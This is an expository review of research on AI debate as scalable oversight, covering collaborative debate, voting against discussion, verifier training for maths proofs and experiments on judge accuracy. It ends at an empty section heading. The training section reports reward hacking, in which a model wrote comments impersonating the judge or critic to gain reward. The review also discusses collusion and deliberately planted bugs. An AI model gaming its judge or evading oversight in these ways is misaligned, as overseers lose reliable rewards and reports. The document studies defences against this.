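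Some later designs give the models a shared goal anyway. *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (Jiang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) starts with two models that disagree, at least one of which is right. In each round the models look for the crux of their disagreement, and each may keep its answer or adopt the other's. They stop when they agree or run out of rounds, and a weaker judge gives the final answer. On expert-level exam questions, judges were right 62.1% of the time, compared with 49.2% after a debate between models that had to defend their original answers.

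Their theory explains how the collaborative rules can help a weak judge. A judge who can't tell which argument is better will be right in about half of ordinary debates. Suppose that under the collaborative rules both models end up right in half the cases, both end up wrong in a fifth, and they still disagree in the rest. A judge who accepts any agreement and otherwise guesses is then right 65% of the time. But the judge also accepts nearly every wrong agreement, which the paper calls an agreement trap, so accuracy depends mainly on the models being supervised.

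Jiang and colleagues deal with collusion by assuming that the models generally follow instructions and reason reliably. They argue that debate is just as vulnerable to fundamentally dishonest models as their method is. That seems too strong, because debate at least rewards an opponent for exposing a lie. Their results are stronger evidence that cooperative models can combine their knowledge than that the method would catch a dishonest model.

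*When and Why Does Multi-Agent Debate Fail and Does It Really Underperform?* (Chen, Niu and colleagues, 2025) proposes rewarding each debater for how much its messages reveal about the right answer. In theory this rules out collusion, but nobody can calculate the reward without already knowing the answer. So in practice the researchers instruct the debaters to fill gaps in each other's evidence, look for weaknesses in their own claims and state how confident they are. A program checks that every quotation matches the source exactly, which stops invented quotes but not a misreading that both debaters share.

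They tested six pairs of models on finding errors in AI-written answers. Their method was the only one that, on average, beat the stronger model working alone, while competitive debate did 14 to 45 points worse on four of the pairs. The score combines accuracy with the share of errors found, and gives more weight to the latter. Their theoretical case is less convincing. They prove that competition does not guarantee the judge any improvement, because debaters may settle into exchanging uninformative messages. But they compare the worst equilibrium for competitive debate with the best one for collaboration, which favours collaboration from the start.

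Debaters who care about the truth may also leave the work of finding it to each other. *Cooperative Dilemmas in Rational Debate* (2025) models debaters who want to reach the truth but also want to keep their own opinions. In short debates, if they care enough about the truth, both argue boldly, which is almost always best for accuracy. In longer debates, one argues boldly while the other makes safer arguments that are less likely to upset its own views. Each would rather the other argued boldly, but would do it alone if necessary. The pair still makes progress, with a modest loss of accuracy.

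## Is debate a way to train models, to check answers or to make answers more accurate?

Researchers use the word "debate" for three practices. Irving and colleagues proposed it as a way to train models, with the judge's verdicts as the reward. Other researchers use debate to help someone decide whether to accept a finished model's answers. In the third practice, usually called multi-agent debate, several copies of a model discuss a question and then agree or vote, which researchers hope will make the answers more accurate. *What Does Multi-Agent Debate Actually Change?* (Qian, 2026) describes overseeing answers and generating them as "two related but distinct purposes". Oversight can mean either training a model or checking its answers.

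### One program, three uses

Suppose a user wants a program that finds the smallest number of rooms needed for a list of meetings. Such a program could easily have a bug that treats a meeting ending at 10:00 as overlapping with one starting at 10:00.

In training, Alice writes the program and Bob attacks it by telling the judge to test it with one meeting from 9:00 to 10:00 and another from 10:00 to 11:00. One room is enough, but the program returns two. The judge can check this without understanding the rest of the code, so Bob wins, and training makes programs like Alice's less likely. After enough such problems, the model should write correct programs for users without any debate. Irving and colleagues mention that a trained model could still simulate debates to strengthen its answers, but their proposal doesn't depend on this.

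When debate is used to check answers, the model has already finished training. For example, it writes a program, a second model looks for faults, and the user or a weaker model decides whether to accept the program. If the debate exposes a bug, the judge can reject the program, but the model that wrote it hasn't changed and may make the same mistake again.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues' work on doubly efficient debate uses debate both to train models and to check their answers. Once the model is in use, the debaters, Alice and Bob, still follow the protocol but without human feedback, and the user trusts Alice's output unless Bob points out a flaw. This requires a debate for every answer, and it only works if Bob keeps reporting flaws when nobody is rewarding him for it.

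In multi-agent debate, three copies of the model each write a program, read the other two and revise their own. If two of them make the mistake about 10:00, they may correct it after reading the third program, or the third copy may adopt their bug. There is no judge, and the copies aren't rewarded for being right.

Some experiments fall between these categories. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) studies whether a weaker model's verdicts would make good training rewards. One model wrote a program, a second agreed or disagreed with it, and the weaker model gave a verdict. No model was trained on these verdicts, so the results are evidence about using debate to check answers.

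### Discussion among copies

*Improving Factuality and Reasoning in Language Models through Multiagent Debate* (Du, Li and colleagues, 2023) introduced the discussion method, using a model behind ChatGPT. Each copy of the model answered a question alone, then read the other copies' answers and updated its own. In one example, the copies had to count the gems in a chest with 175 diamonds, 35 fewer rubies than diamonds, and twice as many emeralds as rubies. One copy answered 225 and another 595. After reading the other's working, the first copy changed its answer to 560, and a round later to 595, which is correct.

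With three copies of a model and two rounds, discussion raised accuracy on arithmetic to 81.8%, compared with 67.0% for a single answer and 69.0% for a vote among copies that answered independently. On grade-school mathematics problems, accuracy was 85.0% with discussion, 77.0% for a single answer and 81.0% for a vote. The copies almost always ended up agreeing, and they sometimes reached the right answer after all of them had started out wrong. Prompts that made them slower to change their answers led to longer discussions and better final answers.

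Discussion takes more computation than a vote among the same copies, because each copy answers several times and reads what the others wrote. In a fair test, the vote should get as much computation as the discussion.

### Discussion against voting at equal cost

The usual alternative to debate is self-consistency, which samples one model several times and takes the most common answer. Ferreira, Liu and Zheng (2026), in *Beyond Symmetric Agents*, compared the two methods on 23 models with openly available weights. Three copies of a model discussed each question for three rounds, while self-consistency used nine independent answers. The two methods were about equally accurate, but discussion took 1.6 times as long and used 3.4 times as many tokens (the word fragments that models read and write), mostly because the copies reread each other's answers. Nearly all the benefit of discussion came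 from the first exchange.

In *Debate or Vote*, Choi, Zhu and Li (2025) had five copies of a small model discuss questions from seven tests. Taking a vote on the copies' first answers took less computation than the discussion and was more accurate on average. On arithmetic, where Du and colleagues had found a large gain from discussion, the vote reached 99% with one model, while discussion in Du and colleagues' format reached 76%.

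Two other comparisons favour discussion. *Multi-Agent Reasoning Improves Compute Efficiency* (Wunderlich, Kaesberg and colleagues, 2026) tested it on 1,000 hard multiple-choice questions from the MMLU-Pro set. *MADIAVE* (2025) tested it on inferring product attributes that a listing doesn't state, with ten model calls for each method.

The table shows average accuracy, using the best discussion format for the seven tests and the best setting of each method for MMLU-Pro.

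| Model and questions | One answer | Several answers and a vote | Discussion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 23 open models, mathematics and general knowledge | 80.4% | 84.8% | 84.4% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, seven tests | 72.1% | 76.9% | 73.8% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, the same seven tests | 62.0% | 72.4% | 69.9% |
| Llama 3.1 70B, MMLU-Pro | 64.3% | 68.7% | 70.0% |
| GPT-4o, product attributes | 85.7% | 86.7% | 87.9% |

Discussion's lead on MMLU-Pro is 13 questions in 1,000, which could easily be chance. Wunderlich and colleagues got a larger gain, to 71.4%, from a related method called mixture-of-agents, in which models combine each other's drafts in several layers. So exchanging answers may sometimes be worth the extra computation, but its advantage over voting is small and unreliable.

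A developer could also use the same number of tokens to let one copy think for longer. *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning* (Tran and Kiela, 2026) tested this on questions that require combining several facts. With 1,000 tokens of reasoning, one copy averaged 41.8% and discussion 38.8%. With 10,000 tokens, the averages were almost equal, at 42.6% and 42.0%. But discussion did better with the strongest model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, on the harder of the two question sets.

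Results on programming are mixed. In *If Multi-Agent Debate is the Answer, What is the Question?*, Zhang, Cui and colleagues (2025) tested five discussion methods on benchmarks including HumanEval, a set of short programming tasks. GPT-4o-mini solved 78.1% of these tasks when it reasoned step by step alone, 68.1% with Du and colleagues' method, and 85.6% with AgentVerse, which assigns different roles to copies of the model. They give no score for voting on these tasks, where votes are hard to count because two correct programs rarely match line by line. Across all nine benchmarks and four models, no discussion method beat a single step-by-step answer in more than 20% of cases.

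Most of these experiments used small or old models. Ferreira and colleagues chose small ones because the strongest models already get nearly everything right on such tests. The results therefore provide little evidence about whether discussion would help today's best models with problems they still fail.

### Why a vote does so well

Choi and colleagues offer a mathematical explanation. In their model, each copy keeps a weight for every possible answer, and hearing an answer adds one to that answer's weight. Suppose a copy gives the right answer a weight of 6 and the wrong one a weight of 4, so its belief in the right answer is 60%. It then hears five answers, each with a 60% chance of being right. On average, the weights rise to 9 and 6, which leaves the belief at 60%. A process like this, whose expected value never changes, is called a martingale.

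A majority vote is more accurate than a single copy's answer because independent errors partly cancel out. If each of five copies is right 60% of the time and there are only two possible answers, the majority is right 68% of the time.

This model includes the number of copies that give each answer, but not the quality of their arguments. If copies could recognise the better argument, discussion would raise their average accuracy. In Choi and colleagues' experiments, average accuracy stayed roughly flat from round to round. Bertalanič and Fortuna (2026), in *The Cost of Consensus*, found that small models often dropped correct reasoning after reading other copies' answers, and in some settings adopted the majority's answer 85.5% of the time. Ferreira and colleagues found that debate produced more corrections than new mistakes, but voting over the same number of answers was at least as accurate.

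### Why results don't carry over

| | Training | Checking | Multi-agent debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who decides? | A judge weaker than the debaters | A person or a weaker model | The copies, by agreeing or voting |
| Does winning earn a reward? | Yes, and the reward changes the model | Not at the time | No |
| Do the debaters know more than whoever decides? | Yes | Usually | No |
| Must the method withstand a model that wants to mislead? | Yes | Yes | No, it assumes every copy wants the right answer |

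The poor results for discussion are not strong evidence against debate as oversight. Copies of one model know roughly the same things, so they may have little to teach each other, but a weaker judge can learn from them. Voting also doesn't solve the judge's problem. Suppose two thirds of a model's attempts at the meeting-room program contain the bug. If we count programs that treat 10:00 the same way as agreeing, a vote among nine attempts picks a program with the bug 86% of the time. The user can see which version is most common but can't tell whether it is right. A single critic who points to the two meetings would show the user the bug.

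Good results from discussion between copies of a model wouldn't show that debate is safe. If a model planted a bug on purpose, its copies might have the same goal and leave the bug in. Training with opposed rewards is meant to prevent this by rewarding one copy for exposing the bug.

Qian had groups of models discuss 50 opinion questions under friendly, neutral or hostile instructions. Hostile instructions made the models report far less agreement, but in over 90% of comparisons between a model's first and last positions, the model chose the same option. A discussion can't improve the group's answer if nobody changes their mind, but this isn't a problem when there is a judge, because only the judge has to be persuaded. However, the judge shouldn't treat a heated exchange as a sign that the models really disagree, since the instructions may have produced it.

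Debate may work for checking answers but fail as a training method, because a model in training has many thousands of debates in which to find and exploit a judge's blind spot. If debate fails at checking, the cause may be that untrained debaters are bad at finding flaws, so training could still succeed. Experiments on judges' accuracy and experiments on training debaters to win therefore test different things.

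### Criticising the critic in mathematics

The Chinese company DeepSeek has already used something close to debate in large-scale training on mathematical proofs. *DeepSeekMath-V2* (Shao, Luo and colleagues, 2025) describes how one model criticises a proof and another criticises the criticism. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* calls this training "debate-like".

The critic, which the researchers call a verifier, lists a proof's flaws and gives it a score of 0, 0.5 or 1. Mathematicians have already scored the same proof, and the verifier's reward is

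1 − |its score − the mathematicians' score|.

The verifier can still give a bad proof the right score while inventing the flaws. To discourage this, the researchers trained a meta-verifier to rate the verifier's criticisms on whether the flaws are real and justify the score, and multiplied the verifier's reward by this rating. The average rating rose from 0.85 to 0.96, while the verifier's scores stayed as accurate as before. The meta-verifier supplied those ratings, so they aren't an independent measure.

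The verifier's scores then served as rewards for a model that writes proofs. That model also had to grade its own work, and its reward was

0.76 × the proof's score + 0.24 × the quality of its self-assessment.

If a proof deserves 0 and the model's self-assessment also gives it 0, with a sound explanation, the model earns 0.24. It earns nothing if it rates the proof as perfect. A perfect proof with an accurate self-assessment earns 1.

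The finished model solved five of the six problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad. It also scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam competition for undergraduates, where the best human score was 90. Criticism also served as a check after training. For the hardest problems, the model wrote 64 proofs, criticised each one 64 times and revised the best of them for up to 16 rounds.

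The method most resembles debate used for training, because the criticism determines the reward. But it isn't a zero-sum game, because the verifier is rewarded for agreeing with mathematicians, whether or not that lowers the score of the model that wrote the proof. That model also can't reply to the criticism before receiving its score. Mathematicians could grade these proofs themselves, so the results don't show what would happen on questions that no supervisor can judge.

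The last two rounds of training came closer to that situation, because an automated process replaced the human graders. It gave a proof full marks if repeated checks found no genuine flaw. Shao and colleagues report that these marks agreed well with expert judgment. But if the verifier always misses some kind of flaw, the process marks proofs with only that kind of flaw as correct, and training then encourages more of them.

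*AdvancedMathBench* (2026) describes another verifier whose training rewards depend on a meta-verifier. The verifier accepts a proof only if it passes eight separate checks. If each check had an independent 30% chance of detecting a flaw, at least one would detect it 94% of the time. The system scored 82.1 out of 100 on a measure that penalises both missed flaws and false alarms, well ahead of OpenAI's GPT-5.5.

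## Does hearing a debate make judges more accurate?

Most experiments on debate test it as a way of checking answers. Researchers show a judge a debate between people or models who have not trained against that judge, and count how often the judge picks the right answer. Debate has helped most clearly when the debaters could read a text that the judge couldn't. When the judge could see everything, results have varied with the models, the questions and the alternative researchers compared debate with.

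### What debate has to beat

The usual alternative to debate is consultancy, which Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023) introduced in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*. A single consultant argues for one answer, and the judge can ask questions. As in ordinary RLHF, nobody argues the other side.

In the original version of consultancy, the consultant has to defend the wrong answer half of the time. A judge who always accepts the consultant's answer is therefore right only half of the time, so debate can look good by comparison without being very accurate. In open consultancy, the consultant picks its own answer. If it picks correctly 74% of the time, a judge who always accepts its answer will also be right 74% of the time, and debate has to be more accurate than that to do better.

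A fair test also includes the judge working alone, because a persuasive consultant can leave the judge worse off than no help at all, and because people may already know some of the answers. Recchia and colleagues reanalysed earlier work in which a simple oversight protocol seemed to help, and suggested that people may have answered for themselves whenever they knew the answer.

Judge accuracy may not be the best measure either. Pallavi Sudhir, Kaunismaa and Panickssery (2025), in *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Mechanisms*, argue that the usual debate experiments don't generalise to other protocols. They propose measuring how much better an AI does by telling the truth than by lying, which is more relevant to training.

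### Debaters who can read the text

Several experiments use QuALITY, a set of multiple-choice questions about long passages. Most test readers got the hard questions wrong after skimming the passage for 45 seconds. In two papers from 2022, Alicia Parrish and colleagues found that neither single-turn nor two-turn debates helped people answer such questions.

Michael and colleagues got a better result a year later. Their judges had not read the story and saw only the arguments and the short quotes the debaters chose to reveal. The debaters were people with experience in competitive debating, according to Michael's talk *Empirical Progress on Debate*. Judges were right 84% of the time after a debate and 74% of the time after a consultancy. According to Zhang and colleagues, many of the mistakes in consultancy happened because the consultant had obscured the relevant evidence. In a debate, the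 opponent could have quoted it.

Language models then replaced the human debaters. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024), Khan, Hughes and colleagues gave two models the passage and had each argue for a different answer. Model judges without the passage were right 76% of the time after a debate and 48% of the time when they heard no arguments. For human judges, the figures were 88% and 60%.

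Khan and colleagues also made the debaters more persuasive without training them, for example by having a model write several arguments and keeping the one that a judge model found most convincing. This made judges more accurate, including judges who had no part in selecting the arguments. On these questions, being more persuasive helped the honest side more than the dishonest side.

*Anthropic Fall 2023 Debate Progress Update* reports a smaller benefit. A version of Claude 2 that had not yet been trained as a judge answered 73.1% of 500 questions correctly after reading an argument for each answer, compared with 67.2% without the arguments. The two debaters never saw each other's arguments, because earlier models had failed to engage with an opponent over several rounds. A program checked each quotation against the passage, and the judge was told to trust only quotations that matched.

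In all these experiments, the debaters' main advantage over the judge was access to a text, so an opponent could help a great deal just by quoting what the other side left out. Elasky and colleagues note that debate's advantage shrinks when the judge can read the passage too, which suggests that part of the gain came from finding evidence rather than checking arguments. An AI that reasons better than its supervisor poses a different problem, because the supervisor may have all the evidence and still not see what follows from it.

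### Judges who can see the whole problem

Zachary Kenton and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested this in 2024 with weak models judging stronger ones on mathematics, programming, logic and questions about images. Debate still beat consultancy when the consultant had to argue for the wrong answer half the time, but by a smaller margin than in the hidden-text experiments. Debate did little better than letting the judge answer alone.

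The judge's ability seems to matter. In *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025) ran debates on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions. More capable judges picked the right side more often, while making both debaters stronger changed little. This is encouraging, but the set-up assumes that the debaters really argue against each other.

Good tests of debate are also hard to build. In *NYU Code Debates*, researchers at New York University asked people with no programming experience to judge which of two outputs a piece of code would produce, with help from GPT-4 Turbo or Claude 3 Opus. The project ended after two pilots, partly because the models argued poorly for wrong answers on easy questions, according to *NYU Code Debates Update/Postmortem*. When the dishonest side argues badly, a win for the honest side is little evidence that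 debate works.

Elasky and colleagues avoided this problem by not requiring either debater to lie. A proposer answers a question, a critic (a copy of the same model) agrees or disagrees, and a weaker model gives the verdict. They compared this with open consultancy, in which the proposer defends its answer without a critic. The May 2026 study used 976 programming-contest problems and 120 visual logic puzzles from ARC-AGI-2. *When does debate help a weak judge?* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) later added olympiad mathematics.

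Each judge's score is its macro-F1, an average of how well it identifies right answers and how well it identifies wrong ones. A judge that accepted every puzzle answer from Claude Opus 4.6 would be right 60.8% of the time but score only 37.8 out of 100, because it would identify none of the wrong answers. The table gives the judges' scores, with the debater named before the judge.

| Questions and models | Answer only | Answer and defence (consultancy) | Answer and one criticism | Full debate |
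|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logic, Gemini 3.1 Pro and 3 Flash | 71.9 | 76.6 | 89.6 | 90.6 |
| Logic, Opus 4.6 and 4.5 | 62.1 | 61.5 | 76.1 | 77.3 |
| Code, Qwen3.5-122B and 35B | 66.1 | 69.2 | 84.6 | 83.3 |
| Code, gpt-oss-120B and 20B | 78.9 | 77.7 | 77.3 | 79.1 |
| Code, Qwen3.5-35B and Qwen3-4B | 72.9 | 74.1 | 75.2 | 73.9 |
| Maths, Qwen3.5-122B and 35B | 64.1 | 53.5 | 70.9 | 69.0 |
| Maths, gpt-oss-120B and 20B | 75.0 | 68.2 | 72.7 | 74.6 |
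| Maths, Qwen3.5-35B and Qwen3-4B | 62.5 | 54.1 | 62.5 | 57.5 |

Debate beat consultancy clearly in five of the eight rows. In the three successful pairings of the May study, judges improved mostly by accepting wrong answers less often, by 7 to 10 percentage points. They rejected right answers about as often as before. This kind of improvement is more useful for training, because accepting a wrong answer rewards a mistake.

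In the mathematics rows, the measured benefit of debate depends on what it is compared with. All three judges did worse after reading the proposer's defence (consultancy) than after seeing only the answer. With gpt-oss, debate scored 6.4 points higher than consultancy but no higher than the answer alone. The benefit also depends on the judge's prompt. On code, debate's gain over consultancy for the larger Qwen models fell from 14.0 points to 7.3 with a simpler prompt, because the consultancy score rose.

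Julian Michael, who led the 2023 study, worried in a comment that macro-F1 might favour debate. Consultancy makes judges say "right" more often, and lopsided verdicts lower macro-F1 even when judges are only guessing. Elasky and colleagues checked this for the larger Qwen models on code. If the judges had guessed at random but said "right" as often as the real ones, the macro-F1 scores for debate and consultancy would have differed by about one point, far less than the actual gap. In the five cases where debate succeeded, plain accuracy was between 2.5 and 10.9 points higher than with consultancy, with the largest gains on the logic puzzles.

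### When a criticism helps

In the May study, whether criticism helped depended on whether the critic could tell right answers from wrong ones better than the judge could from the answer alone. On code, the gpt-oss critic was slightly worse at this than its judge, and the smaller Qwen critic was better by only 0.7 points, so the judges had little to learn from either. Checking an answer was easier than producing one for every debater in the study, including those whose criticism didn't help, so this doesn't explain why some succeeded and others failed.

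The judge also has to act on the criticism. One contest problem asks for a tree of n points whose subtree sizes add up to a given total s. (A point's subtree is the point itself and everything below it.) The smallest possible total is 2n − 1, when every point except the root is directly below the root. The proposer's program rejected only totals below n, so it missed the impossible totals from n to 2n − 2.

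Without a critic, the judge tried the sample cases and one trivial case, found no problem and accepted the program. The critic pointed out the true minimum total and gave a case where the program failed. The judge worked out the minimum for itself and tried n = 3 and s = 3. No such tree exists, because the total must be at least 5, but the program allowed it. The judge changed its verdict after checking one small claim about the problem, without needing to solve it.

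Elasky and colleagues contrast this with a failure by gpt-oss. The critic correctly warned that a program broke when n = 0. The judge wrote out a table of checks, including a special case for zero that the program didn't contain, and confidently dismissed the criticism.

The researchers reviewed transcripts to measure how often a judge who reached the correct verdict had done its own checking. In the three successful pairings of the May study, the rate was at least 91% in debates. The gpt-oss judge did its own checking in 82% of consultancies but only 31% of debates. Once a critic appeared, it tended to summarise what each side had said.

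The successful judges may also have trusted the critic more than these figures suggest, because the figures cover only correct verdicts and a judge can check an argument and still be swayed by it. In the larger Qwen pairing, the judge's recall, the share of cases it identified correctly, was 87.5% when the critic was right and 46.6% when the critic was wrong. Some of that drop is probably due to harder questions, since a critic tends to be wrong on those. But Elasky and colleagues suspect that much of the benefit came from judges "rubber stamping" a more knowledgeable critic, despite instructions to check both sides.

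Rubber-stamping does little harm if the critic is honest, but it would be disastrous if the critic were trying to mislead. Michael objected that this set-up sounds more like a grader with some help than like adversarial debate. Elasky and colleagues agree that it isn't adversarial. They let the critic choose its side to make a fair comparison with open consultancy, and they plan to test zero-sum versions under training. Their results so far show that an independent opinion from a better-informed model helps a weak judge, but not that an honest debater beats a dishonest one.

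The critic and judge in every pairing also came from the same model family. One reader pointed out that this might help the judge follow the critic's reasoning, but might also mean that both miss the same mistakes.

### One criticism is nearly enough

Almost all of the benefit came from the critic's first message. In the May study's successful pairings, judges who read only that message gave the same verdict as judges who read the full debate in 94% to 99% of cases. A developer checking answers in these subjects could therefore save computation by asking for one independent criticism and skipping the rebuttals.

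This result fits poorly with the theory, in which each further reply lets the judge settle harder questions. But the questions in these experiments didn't need many replies, since one input on which a program fails is enough to reject it. A question such as whether a research plan is sound may need several rounds before the debaters reach anything the judge can check. The debaters also weren't trained to use later rounds, so rebuttals might still help debaters who have learned to use them.

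These were also free-form debates, in which both sides argue in ordinary prose about the whole answer. *Investigating the limits of free-form debate as a scalable oversight strategy* (Tan, Tsyplenkov and colleagues, 2026) examines the weaknesses of that format. Researchers have done far less testing of protocols that narrow a dispute to one small claim and set rules about what each side must commit to.

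### Judges who already have an opinion

The judges in the 2023 experiment had no strong views about the stories, and Michael and colleagues warned that confirmation bias might change the result. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026), Carro, Mester and colleagues tested judges who began with an opinion, which was false for about half of them.

The study used pairs of true and false statements about ten scientific and technological subjects that few people know well. One false statement, for example, was that American policy in the 1970s supported early research into supersonic aircraft, when it actually restricted an existing market. Someone who thinks these aircraft never existed is likely to believe it. Each participant picked a statement, read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, and picked again. Each debater had three turns of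 up to 100 words. Neither had a hidden text, so any advantage came from what the model already knew and how well it argued.

Among people who read a debate, accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%. Among those who talked to a single consultant, it fell from 51.3% to 48.8%, a change that could easily be due to chance. Debate also seemed to help a third group, who answered a different question on the same subject afterwards, but that result wasn't statistically significant.

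The improvement after a debate is probably real, but it only weakly supports debate. Accuracy would have risen from 41% to 50% if people had dropped their opinions and guessed. Judging from the percentages, the debate group had only about 90 people, too few to show that its final accuracy was better than guessing. The two groups also started ten percentage points apart, and the difference between their final scores could easily be due to chance.

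People were right more often when they were confident. Across the people who read debates, including those who later discussed them in groups, 61.3% of verdicts were right. Among the 27.6% of verdicts given with confidence of 85 or more out of 100, three quarters were right. Khan and colleagues had also found that people judged their own reliability better after a debate than after a consultancy. A developer could act only on confident verdicts, but this would leave most questions undecided.

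The same debates had mixed effects on models. The next table leaves out the experiments in which the researchers assigned models an opinion.

| Judge | Right before the debate | Right after it |
|---|---|---|
| People | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| GPT-5.2 | 84.8% | 90.4% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.9% | 96.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.8% | 91.3% |
| GPT-4o | 86.4% | 84.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3% | 78.9% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 72.3% | 47.5% |

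Only the changes for people, GPT-5.2 and the small Gemma model were statistically significant. Claude Sonnet 4 was still far more accurate after the debate than people were, although the paper's title makes people sound like the better judges. The larger models probably knew most of the facts from their training data, so they could learn little from a debate but could still be talked out of a right answer. Claude Sonnet 4 lost about as much accuracy after a consultancy as after a debate.

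Carro and colleagues also instructed models to hold a false opinion. Claude Sonnet 4 picked the true statement 13.1% of the time before the debate and 8.1% afterwards. Gemini 2.5 Pro improved from 3.5% to 20.2%. These figures are hard to interpret because the instructions told the model both to answer from its assigned point of view and to change its mind if the arguments were strong enough. A model that didn't change its answer may just have been following the first instruction.

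Debate may work best when the gap between debaters and judge is moderate. Kenton and colleagues found that debate could reduce accuracy when the judge was much weaker than the debaters or was the same model. Carro and colleagues think their results for models fit this pattern, with Gemma too weak to assess the arguments and Claude Sonnet 4 perhaps too close to the debaters to need them. They call the explanation tentative because they didn't vary the gap on its own. Human judges don't fit the pattern neatly, because they improved even though their gap with the debaters was presumably the largest.

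### Panels of judges

Carro and colleagues found that grouping people's verdicts, which might correct individual mistakes, added only between one and four percentage points to accuracy after a debate. People in the sample were right 61.3% of the time on their own after a debate. A majority vote of the grouped verdicts was right 62.5% of the time, up from 43.1% before the debate. Weighting each vote by the person's confidence gave an accuracy of 65.3%, up from 45.8%.

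Discussing a debate after reading it did not measurably improve judges' accuracy. Accuracy went from 63.0% to 62.2% among people who talked in small groups for three to ten minutes. Among those who discussed the debate with two AI models, each arguing for one of the statements, it went from 54.3% to 57.1%, an increase that could be due to chance.

The researchers built panels of models in which a narrow majority started with either the true or the false opinion. In panels of three copies of Claude Sonnet 4, requiring a unanimous verdict lowered accuracy from 49.0% to 44.0%. Accuracy fell even in panels with a correct majority, from 92.6% to 81.9%. When the panel didn't have to agree, members in the minority gave up a right answer 25.8% of the time and a wrong one only 17.7% of the time, so discussion favoured the false side. Increasing the number of judges from three to seven didn't reliably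 improve accuracy under any voting or discussion rule.

Mixed panels did better. When the seven judges came from several companies' models and were assigned different personas, discussion raised accuracy from 58.3% to 64.3%, and members were more likely to abandon a wrong minority view than a right one. A mixed panel helps only with mistakes that its members don't share. Carro and colleagues changed the models and the personas together, so either change could have caused the improvement.

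## Does training models to win debates reward truth or persuasion?

Debate training rewards whatever convinces the judge. Truth affects the reward only if an opponent can expose a false answer and the judge then rejects it. Suppose a judge, after hearing Bob's criticism, rejects 60% of Alice's false answers and 20% of her true ones. Alice then wins 80% of debates when she tells the truth and 40% when she lies, so training favours the truth. But if Bob learns a bluff that makes the judge reject 90% of her answers whether or not they are true, she gains nothing by being right. The same is true if she learns a style so convincing that the judge ignores Bob.

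Irving and colleagues answer this objection by comparing debate with ordinary reward training. Training on human approval also rewards a model for hiding flaws, but debate at least rewards an opponent for pointing them out. The researchers hope the most convincing play will be subtle arguments rather than "misleading salesmanship". To encourage this, they would tell judges to penalize a debater whose statement the opponent has shown to be misleading, even if that leaves the original question unanswered. They also expect skilled debaters to try to reduce or amplify the judge's existing biases, which helps only if reducing them is easier.

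This reply gives a reason to prefer debate to simple approval, but it doesn't show that debate rewards truth, which depends on what models learn from being trained to win.

### Self-play on hidden stories

Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024), in *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, reported the first clear gain from training. Their debaters were small Llama 3 models, and the judge was a version of GPT-4 Turbo. Each debate was about a short story that only the debaters could read. One debater defended the right answer to a question about the story, and the other defended the most tempting wrong answer. Each wrote an opening argument and then a reply.

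The researchers first trained the judge on human verdicts, so that its confidence better matched how often it was right. The debaters then learned to prefer speeches that raised the judge's confidence in their side. Their reward never depended on which answer was correct, yet the judge's accuracy rose by 4 percentage points. Training consultants, who argue without an opponent, to persuade the same judge produced no such improvement.

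In another comparison, the judge read separate arguments from two consultants, one for each answer, and most of debate's advantage over a single consultant disappeared. This suggests that much of the advantage came from reading both sides, and that rebuttals contributed little.

This experiment was a weak test of debate's assumptions. An honest debater could expose a lie by quoting the story, and the judge was a more capable model than the debaters. The researchers also assigned the sides, so the result can't show whether a model free to choose would learn to pick the true answer.

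### Training against a weaker judge

In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) let Alice choose her answer and hid no evidence from the judge. In RLAIF (reinforcement learning from AI feedback), a model's verdicts supply the reward. Reward hacking means earning that reward without doing the task properly.

Alice, a model in the class of Gemini 2.5 Flash, solved a competition-style mathematics problem. Bob, the same model with a different prompt, criticised the solution. A weaker model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, then voted eight times on whether Alice's final answer was right. If six votes favoured Alice, Alice's reward was 0.75 and Bob's was 0.25. The researchers did not train the judge, and they used the correct answers only to measure the results.

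Alice's accuracy on new problems peaked at 74.7% when she trained with Bob, compared with 72.6% when she trained against the judge alone. Training directly on the correct answers reached 77.3%, so debate closed about 45% of the gap. The gain is small, and the researchers acknowledge that their statistics overstate its certainty by treating repeated attempts at the same problem as independent.

The larger difference came after the peak. Without Bob, Alice's reward kept rising while her accuracy fell. The judge was getting worse at telling right answers from wrong ones, which the researchers measured with the Matthews correlation coefficient:

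(TP × TN − FP × FN) / √((TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN))

TP and FN are the numbers of right answers that the judge accepts and rejects, and FP and TN are the numbers of wrong answers it accepts and rejects. Perfect verdicts score 1, and verdicts unrelated to the truth score about 0.

Suppose that 70 of Alice's 100 answers are right, and the judge accepts 63 of those and 6 of the wrong ones. Alice's reward, the share of her answers that the judge accepts, is 69%. The judge's score, the Matthews correlation between its verdicts and the correct ones, is 0.69. If Alice's tricks then lead the judge to accept all 70 right answers and 27 of the 30 wrong ones, her reward rises to 97%, but the judge's score falls to 0.27.

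Alice's tricks included writing comments that impersonated the judge or Bob. She did this in about 90% of her solutions by 30% of the way through training, and in almost all of them by 60%. The judge's written assessments shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became superficial. When Bob took part, Alice didn't learn these tricks, the judge stayed reliable for much longer, and Alice's accuracy levelled off instead of falling.

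Slower training may explain part of this difference, because the researchers cut the learning rate to a quarter for debate and used only half of each batch to train Alice's solutions. A separate experiment gives evidence that the arguments matter. The researchers weakened the judge by removing its hidden reasoning and limiting its response to fewer than fifty words. Bob's criticism helped this judge, and letting Alice reply helped further.

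### When the critic exploits the judge

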